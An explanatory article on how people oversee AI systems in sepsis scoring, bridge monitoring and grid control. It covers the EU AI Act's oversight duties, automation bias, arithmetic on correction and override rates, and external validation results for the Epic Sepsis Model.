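# Human oversight of AI in medicine, bridges and infrastructure: testing, contesting, recognising failure and intervening

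## AI in hospitals, structures and control rooms, and the people who oversee it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means watching an AI system while it is in use, checking its outputs and, where needed, correcting or stopping it. An output is whatever the system produces in one case, such as a score, an alarm, a recommendation, a design or an action. The overseer is the person assigned to oversee the system, usually a nurse or doctor in a hospital, a structural engineer on a bridge, or an operator in an electricity control room.

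All these overseers deal with high-stakes decisions, where an error can cause serious harm that is hard to undo. A missed infection can kill a patient, an undersized column can bring down a floor, and a badly timed repair on a power line can leave a city without power. The settings differ in most other ways, including how long the overseer has to think.

### A hospital: scoring patients for sepsis

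In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment matters, but the early signs are vague. The director of nursing at the software company Epic explained in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that a change in a patient's pulse or temperature can have several causes. A nurse with many patients may miss a pattern as it forms.

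Epic sells hospitals an electronic health record, the system in which staff enter and look up patients' data. The Epic Sepsis Model runs inside that system and uses data already in the record to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the software automatically updates this estimate for hospitalised patients every 20 minutes.

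Hospitals differ in what staff do with a score. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) covers two emergency department sites of a children's health system. There, a score above a set threshold triggered an on-screen alert that interrupted the nurse's work, and clinicians then called a "sepsis huddle", a quick team meeting about that child. Clinicians remained responsible for treatment decisions but had to respond quickly to the alert.

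Tools of this general kind are now common in American hospitals. The office of the US Assistant Secretary for Technology Policy (ASTP, 2025) found that 71% of hospitals reported using predictive AI within their health records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Predictive AI here means statistics and machine learning (software that derives its rules from data) used to classify people or give them a risk score. The count therefore includes scores for billing and scheduling as well as for sepsis, and a hospital with one little-used tool counts the same as one with twenty.

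According to TechTarget, Epic held 42% of the US acute-care market in 2024. The company also offers hospitals one model that scores patients' risk of soon needing intensive care or dying, and another that scores their risk of readmission within 30 days. A flaw in either model can affect patients in many hospitals at once.

### Structures: watching a bridge, sizing a beam

Bridge monitoring usually works over longer periods. *Transforming Structural Engineering* (Dane and Naser, 2025) describes a model that uses readings from sensors on a highway bridge, which measure vibration and strain (how far the material stretches or shortens under load). The model learns the bridge's normal behaviour from these readings. Later departures from that behaviour can be used to predict when metal fatigue, the weakening of metal under repeated loading, might pass a safe limit. Engineers act on the prediction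 by strengthening the bridge or restricting the loads on it, ideally long before a crack appears.

Dane and Naser report that engineers in California and Japan have used AI monitoring to assess buildings immediately after an earthquake, when somebody has to decide quickly whether people may go back inside.

AI is also used in design, before there is a structure to monitor. Engineers at the firm Thornton Tomasetti have a design tool called Asterisk. An engineer enters a building's geometry, the wind and earthquake loads it must withstand, the limits on vibration and the choice of materials. The tool returns the sizes of the structural members, the quantities of material and an estimate of the carbon emitted in making them. The engineer, who is legally responsible for the design, decides what to keep. Months may pass between the first sketch and the pouring of the foundation, which leaves time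 to check the design, but an error missed in checking can remain for the life of the building.

It is hard to tell how common these uses of AI are. Dane and Naser wrote in August 2025 that tools for optimising a design are limited to its early phases and to a few firms, but they do not say how many bridges or buildings are monitored with AI. Their article argues for adoption, and Dane works for the firm behind Asterisk. The article is more useful for understanding what such tools do than for estimating how many are in use.

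### An electricity control room

An electricity grid has to match supply to consumption from moment to moment. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) describes the operator's job as collecting data, evaluating the state of the grid and transferring power, alongside forecasting, scheduling and dispatch (telling power stations how much to generate). Much of the risk comes from planned outages, which companies request so that they can take a line or generator out of service for repair. If the operator approves too many at the wrong time, the grid has little left in reserve.

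The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs the state's largest grid, uses an AI system called Genie on these requests. Open Access Technology International (OATI) supplies Genie, which relies on large language models, AI that takes in and produces ordinary text, as ChatGPT does. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes its parts. One scans each request and its free-form notes, using CAISO's own dictionary of terms, and flags possible discrepancies. Another searches past outages for similar ones. A third compiles nightly summaries for staff who handle transmission, generation and reliability.

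Genie is appealing because of the volume of outage requests. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that CAISO, which coordinates reliability for much of the western United States, receives more than 500 new requests for generator outages and 200 for transmission outages every day. Reviewing them takes analysts about 40 hours per outage day. Each night, before the reviewers start work, Genie analyses over 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes. The reviewers still make the final decisions.

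Those figures come from Khuhro's account of a 2026 conference panel, and Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which sells the system. He describes it as live in production. CAISO's chief executive, Mainzer (2025), still called it a pilot at the end of 2025 in *ISO 2025 Year in Review*. The pilot may have grown into daily use in the months between, but that claim rests on the seller's account.

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, already uses two forecasting tools, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries will hold, and the other predicts how much power very large flexible customers will draw. Both forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, as well as a day and a week ahead, and both update hourly. ERCOT lists emergency advice to operators, including when to cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid, only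 as a potential use.

### Where AI sits in industrial control

Grids, waterworks and factories run on operational technology, the hardware and software that control physical equipment. Engineers commonly sort it into levels with the Purdue model, from devices that touch the physical process up to the company's office networks. In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries used the model to show where AI fits in infrastructure. Their guide, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also covers safe shutdown.

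| Purdue level | What sits there | Example uses of AI, from CISA |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators such as valves and motors | Supplying the data on which engineers train models |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process | Detecting anomalies, balancing loads, maintaining a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Operators' screens and control systems for one process or line | Detecting early signs of equipment trouble and alerting operators |
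| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems covering a whole site or region, with stored operating data | Predicting maintenance needs, recommending steps to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office systems and company-wide data | Improving workflows, analysing operating data, detecting cyber threats |

According to CISA, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data exported from the lower levels. The table includes potential uses as well as established ones, so it is not a count of current uses. Genie fits the table a little awkwardly because it is built on language models, but its recommendations to grid staff look most like level 3.

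The level is a first indication of what an overseer can do. At level 1, a model inside a controller may adjust equipment faster than anyone could read a message about it. At level 3, when a model predicts that a pump needs maintenance, staff have time to meet before deciding what to do.

### Advice, action and three ways of involving a person

An AI system gives advice when its output goes to a person who decides what to do, and takes action when its output directly changes something in the world. The sepsis score, the bridge warning and Genie's flags are advice. *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, from the research organisation RAND, describes two systems that take action. One adjusts the heating and cooling of commercial buildings by itself, and the other shifts electricity use to cheaper hours, for instance by delaying a washing machine until the evening. When RAND modelled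 a bitterly cold week in Europe, the first system more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 percent.

People can take part in such systems in three ways. First, a person may approve each output before it takes effect, as CAISO's reviewers do with outage requests. Engineers often call this having a human in the loop. Second, the system may act while a person monitors it and can step in. For example, an operator might watch a controller balance the load between pumps and switch to manual control if necessary. Third, people may set the rules in advance and let the system handle individual cases, as when a building's owner sets the permitted temperature range and leaves the system to run within it.

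Speed limits how people can oversee AI. RAND describes AI systems creating a grid that operates by the second, much faster than human operators can respond. Nobody can approve each output at that pace, and someone monitoring the system can catch only errors that last long enough to notice.

Many real systems combine the arrangements. In the children's emergency departments, clinicians decided how to respond to each alert, which looks like case-by-case approval. But somebody had chosen the threshold beforehand, and a child whose score stayed below it triggered no alert or huddle. For that child, the AI system worked under a rule set in advance. Something similar could happen on bridges. Dane and Naser describe monitoring systems in which an engineer reviews a warning before it reaches the bridge's owner, but say these systems could save a great deal of staff time by notifying the owner directly.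 The warning would still be advice, but one fewer person would oversee it.

### The people involved and the errors they face

The people who oversee an AI system are rarely the ones it harms. An affected person is someone who bears the result of a decision without operating the system, such as a child in the emergency department, a driver on a bridge, or someone whose lights go out at home. RAND raises the possibility that an AI system could divert energy away from older, less efficient homes if that improved the grid's performance. The people in those homes would be cold, and an operator might not notice because the grid would look well balanced.

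Human oversight usually involves two organisations, a provider that builds or sells the AI system and a deployer that uses it. Epic is the provider of its sepsis model, and a hospital that uses the model is a deployer. OATI is likewise a provider to CAISO. One organisation can be both, as ERCOT is with the forecasting tools it developed for itself, or as a hospital is when it builds its own model. The distinction matters for oversight because a deployer that buys a system may know much less about how it works than the provider does.

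AI systems that look for trouble can make two kinds of error. A miss is a real problem that the system does not flag, such as a septic patient who sets off no alert. A false alarm is a flag where there is no problem, such as a bridge warning caused by a loose sensor. If a hospital lowers the alert threshold on a scoring system, it will usually have fewer misses but more false alarms. CISA warns that false alarms are also a safety risk, because they distract operators and can lead to further human error. Misses are harder to see. Khuhro reports how fast Genie works but gives no figure for the risky outages it fails to flag.

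Whether a person catches these errors depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. A nurse who is worried about a feverish patient but puts off calling the doctor after seeing a low sepsis score may be showing this bias. So may an engineer who accepts a system's beam size without the rough calculation she would have done on a colleague's work. Following an accurate system is often sensible, and overseers can only know whether they are relying on a system too much if somebody has measured its accuracy.

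The first ability that oversight calls for is testing. Testers try to establish how often a system is wrong and in what circumstances, both before it goes into use and while it is running. A system that passed its tests may still break down later, so people also have to notice failure. For example, readings from a damaged bridge sensor may distort every prediction for weeks, and someone has to realise that the whole system has become unreliable.

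Judging an output is a narrower task, and it is still necessary when the system is sound. The nurse must decide whether this alert is right for this child. If she thinks it is wrong, she can override it, which means setting aside or reversing that one output. Intervention is any action by an overseer that changes what the system does, from an override, the smallest form, to stopping it completely.

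Contestation is a challenge that can change a decision, made by the person the decision affects or by someone acting for them. A patient contests her treatment when she asks for a second opinion, but she can hardly contest a risk score she hasn't been told about.

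## What human oversight must include to work

Hospitals, engineering firms and grid operators keep a person beside an AI system because they expect that person to stop its errors from doing harm. The expectation rests on five premises:

1. The system will sometimes make a serious error.
2. A person will notice the error.
3. The person will judge correctly what to do about it.
4. The person can act before the harm happens.
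5. The person will not spoil more good outputs than they rescue.

A child with sepsis may get a risk score that is too low. If the nurse sees nothing odd, she will not question the score. She may feel uneasy about it but still conclude that the child has an ordinary virus. Or she may recognise sepsis but be unable to reach a doctor for three hours. Any one of these failures is enough to leave the child without timely treatment, even if the other steps go well.

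The easiest premise to accept is that AI systems make serious errors. Without such errors to correct, an overseer could only do harm. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, which describes work by the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price, gives the example of an algorithm that detected pneumonia well on X-rays from the hospital where it was developed but failed at other hospitals, because it had learned features of the first hospital's physical environment rather than patients' symptoms.

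The correction rate is the share of wrong outputs that a person puts right. It is found by multiplying the rates at which the person notices errors, judges them correctly and acts in time. If a nurse notices 80% of wrong scores, judges 80% of those correctly, and acts in time on 80% of the ones she has judged correctly, her correction rate is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. About half the errors remain even though she is fairly good at every step. If any of the three rates is zero, she corrects no errors.

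Whether she does more good than harm also depends on her wrongful override rate, the share of right outputs that she changes for the worse. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the correction rate and *w* the wrongful override rate. If spoiling an output costs as much as rescuing one gains, oversight helps only when

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

The more accurate an AI system is, the fewer correct outputs its overseers can spoil before they cancel the benefit of their corrections. Suppose a system produces 4,000 outputs a day, 1% of them wrong, and its overseers correct half of the errors. They fix 20 outputs a day, but they would cancel that benefit by spoiling 20 of the 3,960 correct ones, or one in 198. If only 0.1% of the outputs were wrong, they would fix two a day, and spoiling about one in 2,000 correct outputs would cancel the benefit.

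Errors rarely do equal harm, though. Ordering a blood test for a healthy child does far less damage than leaving sepsis untreated. If the benefit of one rescue equals the harm of ten spoiled outputs, the overseers of the first system can spoil about one in 20 before they do more harm than good.

Adding a human overseer does not always improve on what an AI system does alone. According to BMJ's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), AI systems working alone can outperform people who have access to the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks. The article adds that such studies do not reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. A doctor at the bedside can examine the patient and may learn something that the system has no data on.

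### What an overseer needs

The premises describe what has to happen. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) names four conditions for making it happen and argues that an overseer is effective only if she meets all of them.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. It excludes what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. Self-control means the overseer can choose an action and carry it out. A sleep-deprived doctor may lack it, and so may someone whose mind wanders because the job is uneventful. Fitting intentions mean the overseer wants to reduce the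 risk. A manager who oversees a discharge model while under orders to free beds has a conflict of interest, even if she is well rested and well informed.

To oversee medical AI, clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations and the practical ability to intervene. This list, meant for hospitals, comes from a 2026 commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, which Duke Health summarises in *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*.

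The two lists overlap, but Van de Sande and colleagues split causal power into permission to intervene and the technical means to do it. A nurse may be allowed to overrule an alert but have software that gives her no way to do so, or the software may let her overrule it while her head of department forbids it. Van de Sande and colleagues also list time separately, whereas Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as undermining knowledge and, in extreme cases, causal power. A separate entry for time is probably right, because deployers can measure it and are often tempted to cut it. However, the hospital list does not explicitly cover overseers who are bored or have a conflict of interest.

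*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, defines oversight by its results. Oversight is "meaningful" when a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" when that involvement has a tangible good effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. Involvement that is only a formality does not count. One of the paper's examples is the statistical formula, not necessarily AI, that England's exam regulator used to adjust school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the formula worked.

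A definition based on results catches failures that a list of conditions can miss. An overseer might be informed, rested, well-meaning and free to act, and still spoil more outputs than she corrects. Sterz and colleagues could answer that she lacks epistemic access, since she evidently does not know when to intervene. That may be right, but nobody could tell beforehand from her training record, so someone has to count the outputs she corrects and the ones she spoils. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), the report of a research seminar that adopted the four conditions, suggests measuring how well overseers detect and override wrong outputs.

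### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a regulation passed in 2024, turns several of these conditions into legal duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reproduce the article in full. Its fourth paragraph obliges the provider to supply the system in such a way that overseers can do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

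| Point of Article 14(4) | What the overseer must be able to do | What it might mean in practice |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions | A grid operator knows that a forecasting tool has little data on ice storms and watches it closely during one |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | A nurse knows that a low score may lead her to dismiss her own worry |
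| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | An engineer knows whether a warning means a crack now or a likely crack in ten years |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output | A doctor treats a child for sepsis despite a low score |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state, one in which people can leave it without causing harm | A waterworks operator stops an AI controller and leaves the pumps at a steady speed |

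Points (a) to (c) are mostly about knowledge, and points (d) and (e) about causal power. The list omits how much time an overseer has for each output, and whether she is tired or under pressure to agree.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A hospital that gives a nurse 200 alerts an hour is arguably not supporting her, but the article sets no limit on the number of alerts. Deployers must also monitor the system in use, and suspend its use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

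None of these duties applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components in the supply of electricity and water. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that need an outside safety assessment under the EU laws in Annex I, which covers many medical devices. A beam-sizing tool like Asterisk does not obviously belong to either group. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (Bauer, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, 2026). The Act also exempts many systems already on the market by a cut-off date, until their design changes significantly.

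The law firm Arthur Cox reads the Commission's draft to mean that a high-risk AI system stays high-risk even if a person approves every output, because human review does not change the provider's intended purpose for the system. Freshfields, another law firm, agrees, but adds that the degree of human involvement may affect whether a system qualifies for an exception in Article 6(3), which covers Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm.

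According to Bauer, the draft also limits that exception, so that adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn the output. Sterz and colleagues' pseudo-options express the same idea, since a signature from someone who cannot refuse gives no protection. Bauer heads a compliance firm, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. The Commission published the draft for consultation in May 2026, and even a final version will not be binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

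### The British test

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as health. The definition sets no minimum time for a review. The test applies to significant decisions about individuals, so it could cover a patient's place in a treatment queue but not the load limit on a bridge.

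The EU's Court of Justice applied a similar idea in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. The court asked whether a lender's final decision depended decisively on an automated score, even though an employee had the formal power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, conclude that a decision may still count as automated under EU data protection law even when the provider and deployer have met their oversight duties under the AI Act. A hospital could therefore train its overseers and give them authority, and its decisions could still legally count as automated.

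### Why awareness of automation bias is hard to enforce

Point (b) of Article 14(4) requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier see several obstacles to enforcing this, beginning with the fact that awareness is a state of mind. Providers may be tempted to only print a warning in the manual, which Laux and Ruschemeier consider insufficient because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. A regulator who agrees with them then has to find out whether the warning worked.

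A single case will rarely show whether an overseer had automation bias. Suppose a nurse accepts a low sepsis score that turns out to be wrong. She may have trusted the machine too much, or sensibly relied on a score that is nearly always right. Psychologists usually establish a bias from many decisions, often in experiments, and re-enacting a hospital's oversight as an experiment would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is more practical. An expert could examine what the provider told the overseers about automation bias, or check time stamps for decisions made too quickly to have involved much attention.

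The expert also needs to know what the right decision would have been. In Laux and Ruschemeier's hiring example, a provider might define fair selection as choosing women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. If an employer then interviews three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, but the employer may still judge the process fair. The right decision is easier to establish in medicine, because laboratory tests can often confirm an infection later. But a child who receives antibiotics early may never develop the illness that would have proved the alert right.

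Another problem is who is responsible for automation bias. The Act puts the explicit duty on the provider, who designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, staffing and much of the training, which also affect the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts could read Article 26 as giving deployers a matching duty for the causes they control.

Strict enforcement could also backfire if a provider that fears a fine designs its system to make overseers doubt its outputs, since they might then override too many good ones. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that technical standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including research on biases against relying on it, such as distrust of accurate algorithms.

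Regulators could check compliance with a list of questions, such as whether the system has a stop button and whether the overseer has been trained. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that an organisation could pass such a check without having effective oversight. They describe an empirical test as an alternative, in which overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record how many errors the overseers detect and how accurately they override them. Such tests are expensive, and results from one setting may not hold in another. But they come much closer than a checklist to measuring the correction rate and the wrongful override rate, and the expense is easier to justify where an error can kill someone.

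### Thirty-two seconds per output

Reviewers need enough time to check each output, and a deployer can calculate how much they will have before it buys a system. Suppose a hospital group's AI system produces 4,000 outputs a day, and the group has five reviewers who each work seven hours. Together they have 35 hours, or about 32 seconds for each output if nobody takes a break.

Suppose a hospital group has five people to review 4,000 AI outputs a day. If each person reviews for seven hours, they have about 30 seconds per output, which may be enough to confirm that a form has the right patient's name on it. If a careful review takes five minutes, the group needs 48 reviewers. Five reviewers can carefully check only 420 outputs a day, about a tenth of the total. If 40 of the day's outputs are wrong and the reviewers choose which outputs to check at random, they will see about four of the 40.

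Sterz and colleagues discuss tools that can improve review by selecting which outputs a person should check. If the tenth of outputs selected for review contained half of the 40 wrong ones, reviewers would see 20, and the other 20 would go out unchecked. Sterz and colleagues also describe conformal prediction, in which the system proposes a set of possible answers that has at least a chosen probability of containing the correct one. The system goes ahead alone if the set holds only one answer, and a person chooses if it holds several. On certain tasks, people made more accurate decisions when they could choose only from the proposed set. No person checks the single-answer cases, however, so they depend on the statistical guarantee, which may fail when new patients differ from those in the data used to set it up.

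*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which people with a background in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, or just under 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about other approaches, such as concentrating on borderline cases or learning where the AI was weak. The groups were small and the subject was exam grades, so we can infer little from it about how many errors a tired clinician would miss. But the exercise does suggest that a job designed around checking everything can reduce the motivation that oversight depends on.

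By comparison, the workload that Khuhro reported for CAISO's analysts before Genie works out at nearly three and a half minutes per outage request.

### The Cigna claim reviews

In March 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The rejections relied on PxDx, an ordinary rule-based program rather than AI, which compared the treatment on each claim with the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for it. According to ProPublica, the doctors signed off rejections in batches without opening the patients' files.

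The doctors had the formal authority to disagree with the software, but they lacked the time and, because they hadn't opened the files, the information. Even a skilled doctor could hardly have spotted a patient whose unusual condition justified the treatment. The reviews therefore fail van de Sande and colleagues' conditions of time and knowledge, whether or not the doctors meant well.

Cigna replied that the software sped up payment of routine claims and that the reviews denied nobody care because they took place after treatment. This is relevant to how much harm a wrong rejection did, but it does not show that a doctor could have caught one.

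Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023, and in 2025 the judge allowed part of the case to go ahead. A 2024 California law on insurers' use of AI and other software reserves decisions about medical necessity for licensed professionals, who must consider the patient's own clinical history. The law addresses the unopened files more directly than a rule requiring only a doctor's signature would.

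Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS suggests that the deployer should presume the system is acting on its own and plan its oversight accordingly.

### Objections to relying on a person

Some critics think that rules requiring oversight can do harm. Ben Green analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and found little evidence that people can reliably carry out the oversight they require. If people cannot, the rules may legitimise flawed systems. A hospital could buy a weak model, assign a nurse to watch it and present the arrangement as safe. According to Sterz and colleagues, Green wants organisations to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do so.

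Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed rather than uniformly bad. Operators have caught errors by automated systems in some studies, and researchers now know more about what helps. This only partly answers Green, because success elsewhere does not show that these nurses can oversee this model. But a deployer could meet his demand by testing its overseers along with its software. His argument is a strong objection to untested oversight, but a much weaker one once the oversight has passed such a test.

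In The Lancet in June 2026, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues made a broader criticism of human oversight. *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) reproduces their summary. They argue that human review of medical AI is more symbolic than protective because AI can amplify existing inequities on a very large scale, a single reviewer may miss harms to people who are disadvantaged in several ways at once, and clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from properly questioning an output. They consider continuous human oversight unrealistic and possibly dangerous in many poorer countries, where clinicians have very large numbers of patients.

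They would treat AI as one input to a clinical discussion, give communities the authority to suspend harmful systems, and move liability from clinicians to the organisations that build and deploy the tools. Inequity is hard to detect from the bedside. A nurse who sees one patient at a time cannot tell that a model misses sepsis more often in one ethnic group, so someone has to compare thousands of cases.

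Their remedies also have limits. A community board that can suspend a model has causal power over the whole system, but it cannot correct tonight's score for one child. A clinical discussion that includes AI takes time that the clinicians lack. Van de Sande and colleagues offer a compromise that keeps the clinician's judgement but makes the organisation responsible for the conditions clinicians need to exercise it, from buying the system to retiring it, so that safety does not depend on individual vigilance.

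Price goes further and argues that medicine should depend less on individual clinicians, because most of them have neither the expertise nor the time to evaluate AI. In the short term, he would give them clear and limited oversight tasks, with training and support. In the long term, he wants regulators to evaluate some systems as independent tools that can work safely with little or no clinical supervision, and experts to audit random samples of their outputs afterwards. He thinks this could bring medical expertise to places with few specialists.

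The case for Price's plan is strongest in those places, where the alternative to an unsupervised system may be no diagnosis at all. It is weaker in a well-staffed hospital, because an audit finds an error only after it has affected the patient. Rare errors are also hard to find by sampling. If experts audit 40 of the 4,000 daily outputs in the earlier example, and 1% of outputs are wrong, they will find an error about once every two or three days. Over a year they could estimate the error rate quite well, but the audits would miss most of the patients who received wrong outputs. Price's plan therefore depends much more on what regulators and hospitals learn about a system before it is used on patients.

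## Testing a system before and during use

Testing a system means deliberately running it on cases whose right answers the tester knows or can later establish. A hospital can test a sepsis model by running it on last year's admissions, because those patients' outcomes are on record. A nurse who watches the model's scores during her shift is monitoring it. She may notice something odd, but she cannot tell how often the model is wrong because she does not yet know which of her patients have sepsis.

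A test of this kind produces two main figures, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the problem that the system flags, so a system with low sensitivity misses many of them. Specificity is the share of cases without the problem that the system does not flag, so a system with low specificity raises many false alarms.

Careful deployers start by testing a system on their own past data. Price described a pneumonia algorithm with a flaw that a trial on a second hospital's old X-rays could have exposed before any patient there was at risk. But testing on past data can make a system look better than it is. A blood result that reached the ward at noon may be time-stamped 9 a.m., when the nurse drew the sample, so the test gives the model the result three hours before it would have been available in practice.

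The next step is to run the system silently. It produces live outputs, but staff on the ward work as before without seeing them. Late results and broken data connections now count against the system. Hiding the outputs also prevents them from affecting the records used to judge the system's accuracy. For example, researchers often identify sepsis partly by whether doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. A visible alert can prompt those orders, so it may appear correct partly because of its own effect on doctors.

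The deployer then begins a staged release, in which the system affects real decisions in only a limited number of cases, under close review. If the results are good enough, the deployer widens its use.

Finally, the deployer has to test again after each change that could affect the outputs, such as a new software version, a replacement sensor or a new group of patients. A hospital can keep a set of old cases for this purpose, provided that the developer never uses them to adjust the model. Otherwise the new version may do well on those cases but no better on other patients' cases.

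### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before outsiders had published a large test of it. Epic built the first version from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. That version used penalised logistic regression, a method that gives each piece of patient data a weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the total into a risk. The penalty discourages large weights, which might otherwise fit chance patterns in the training data.

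Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked this claim on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital. About 7% of the hospitalisations involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, its sensitivity was 33% and its specificity 83%.

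For 1,000 patients, those rates work out as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

A nurse who answered every alert would find sepsis in about one in eight patients, and 47 of the 70 septic patients would never set off an alert. Rounding makes little difference to these figures. The study counted 2,552 cases of sepsis, of which the model missed 1,709, and 6,971 hospitalisations with an alert, which works out to 22 true alarms and 159 false ones per 1,000 hospitalisations.

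The false alarms outnumber the true ones mostly because sepsis is uncommon. If half the patients had sepsis, the same model would produce 165 true alarms and 85 false ones. To judge its likely workload, a hospital therefore needs to know how common the condition is among its own patients, as well as the model's sensitivity and specificity.

Epic objected that the Michigan analysis left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. This is a fair point about what a well-prepared hospital might achieve, but many hospitals had not tested the model themselves, and Michigan's patients were getting the scores the model actually produced.

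A second problem was that some of the model's inputs reflected what doctors already suspected. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists the use of antibiotics as a predictor among the likely reasons for the first version's poor results. A doctor who orders antibiotics for suspected sepsis doesn't need an alert about it. In a later study, described by the University of Michigan in 2024, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 53% when they counted only predictions made before anyone ordered a blood culture.

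Results also varied with the hospital and the method. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, AUCs in outside tests of the sepsis model's first version ranged from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83.

### Version 2

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can also adjust it with their own past data. By August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations with 731 hospitals using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

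The 2026 study tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had adjusted it beforehand. When the alerts switched to version 2, the old version kept running silently, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. To compare the sites, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of cases. The counts in this table are calculated from the published rates.

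| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% | Caught per 1,000 visits | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 25 | 16 | about 165 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 38 | 26 | about 110 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 21 | 14 | about 60 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 11 | 7 | about 40 |

The column of scores is the best argument for local testing. Catching 60% of cases at Michigan required a threshold as low as 14. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, its alerts would have caught a smaller share, and the nurses could not have known this from the screen.

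The table also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count, because Version 2's scores are unreliable in that hour without one. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model flags none of them in time, its rate for all septic patients at Michigan is about 42%, rather than 60%.

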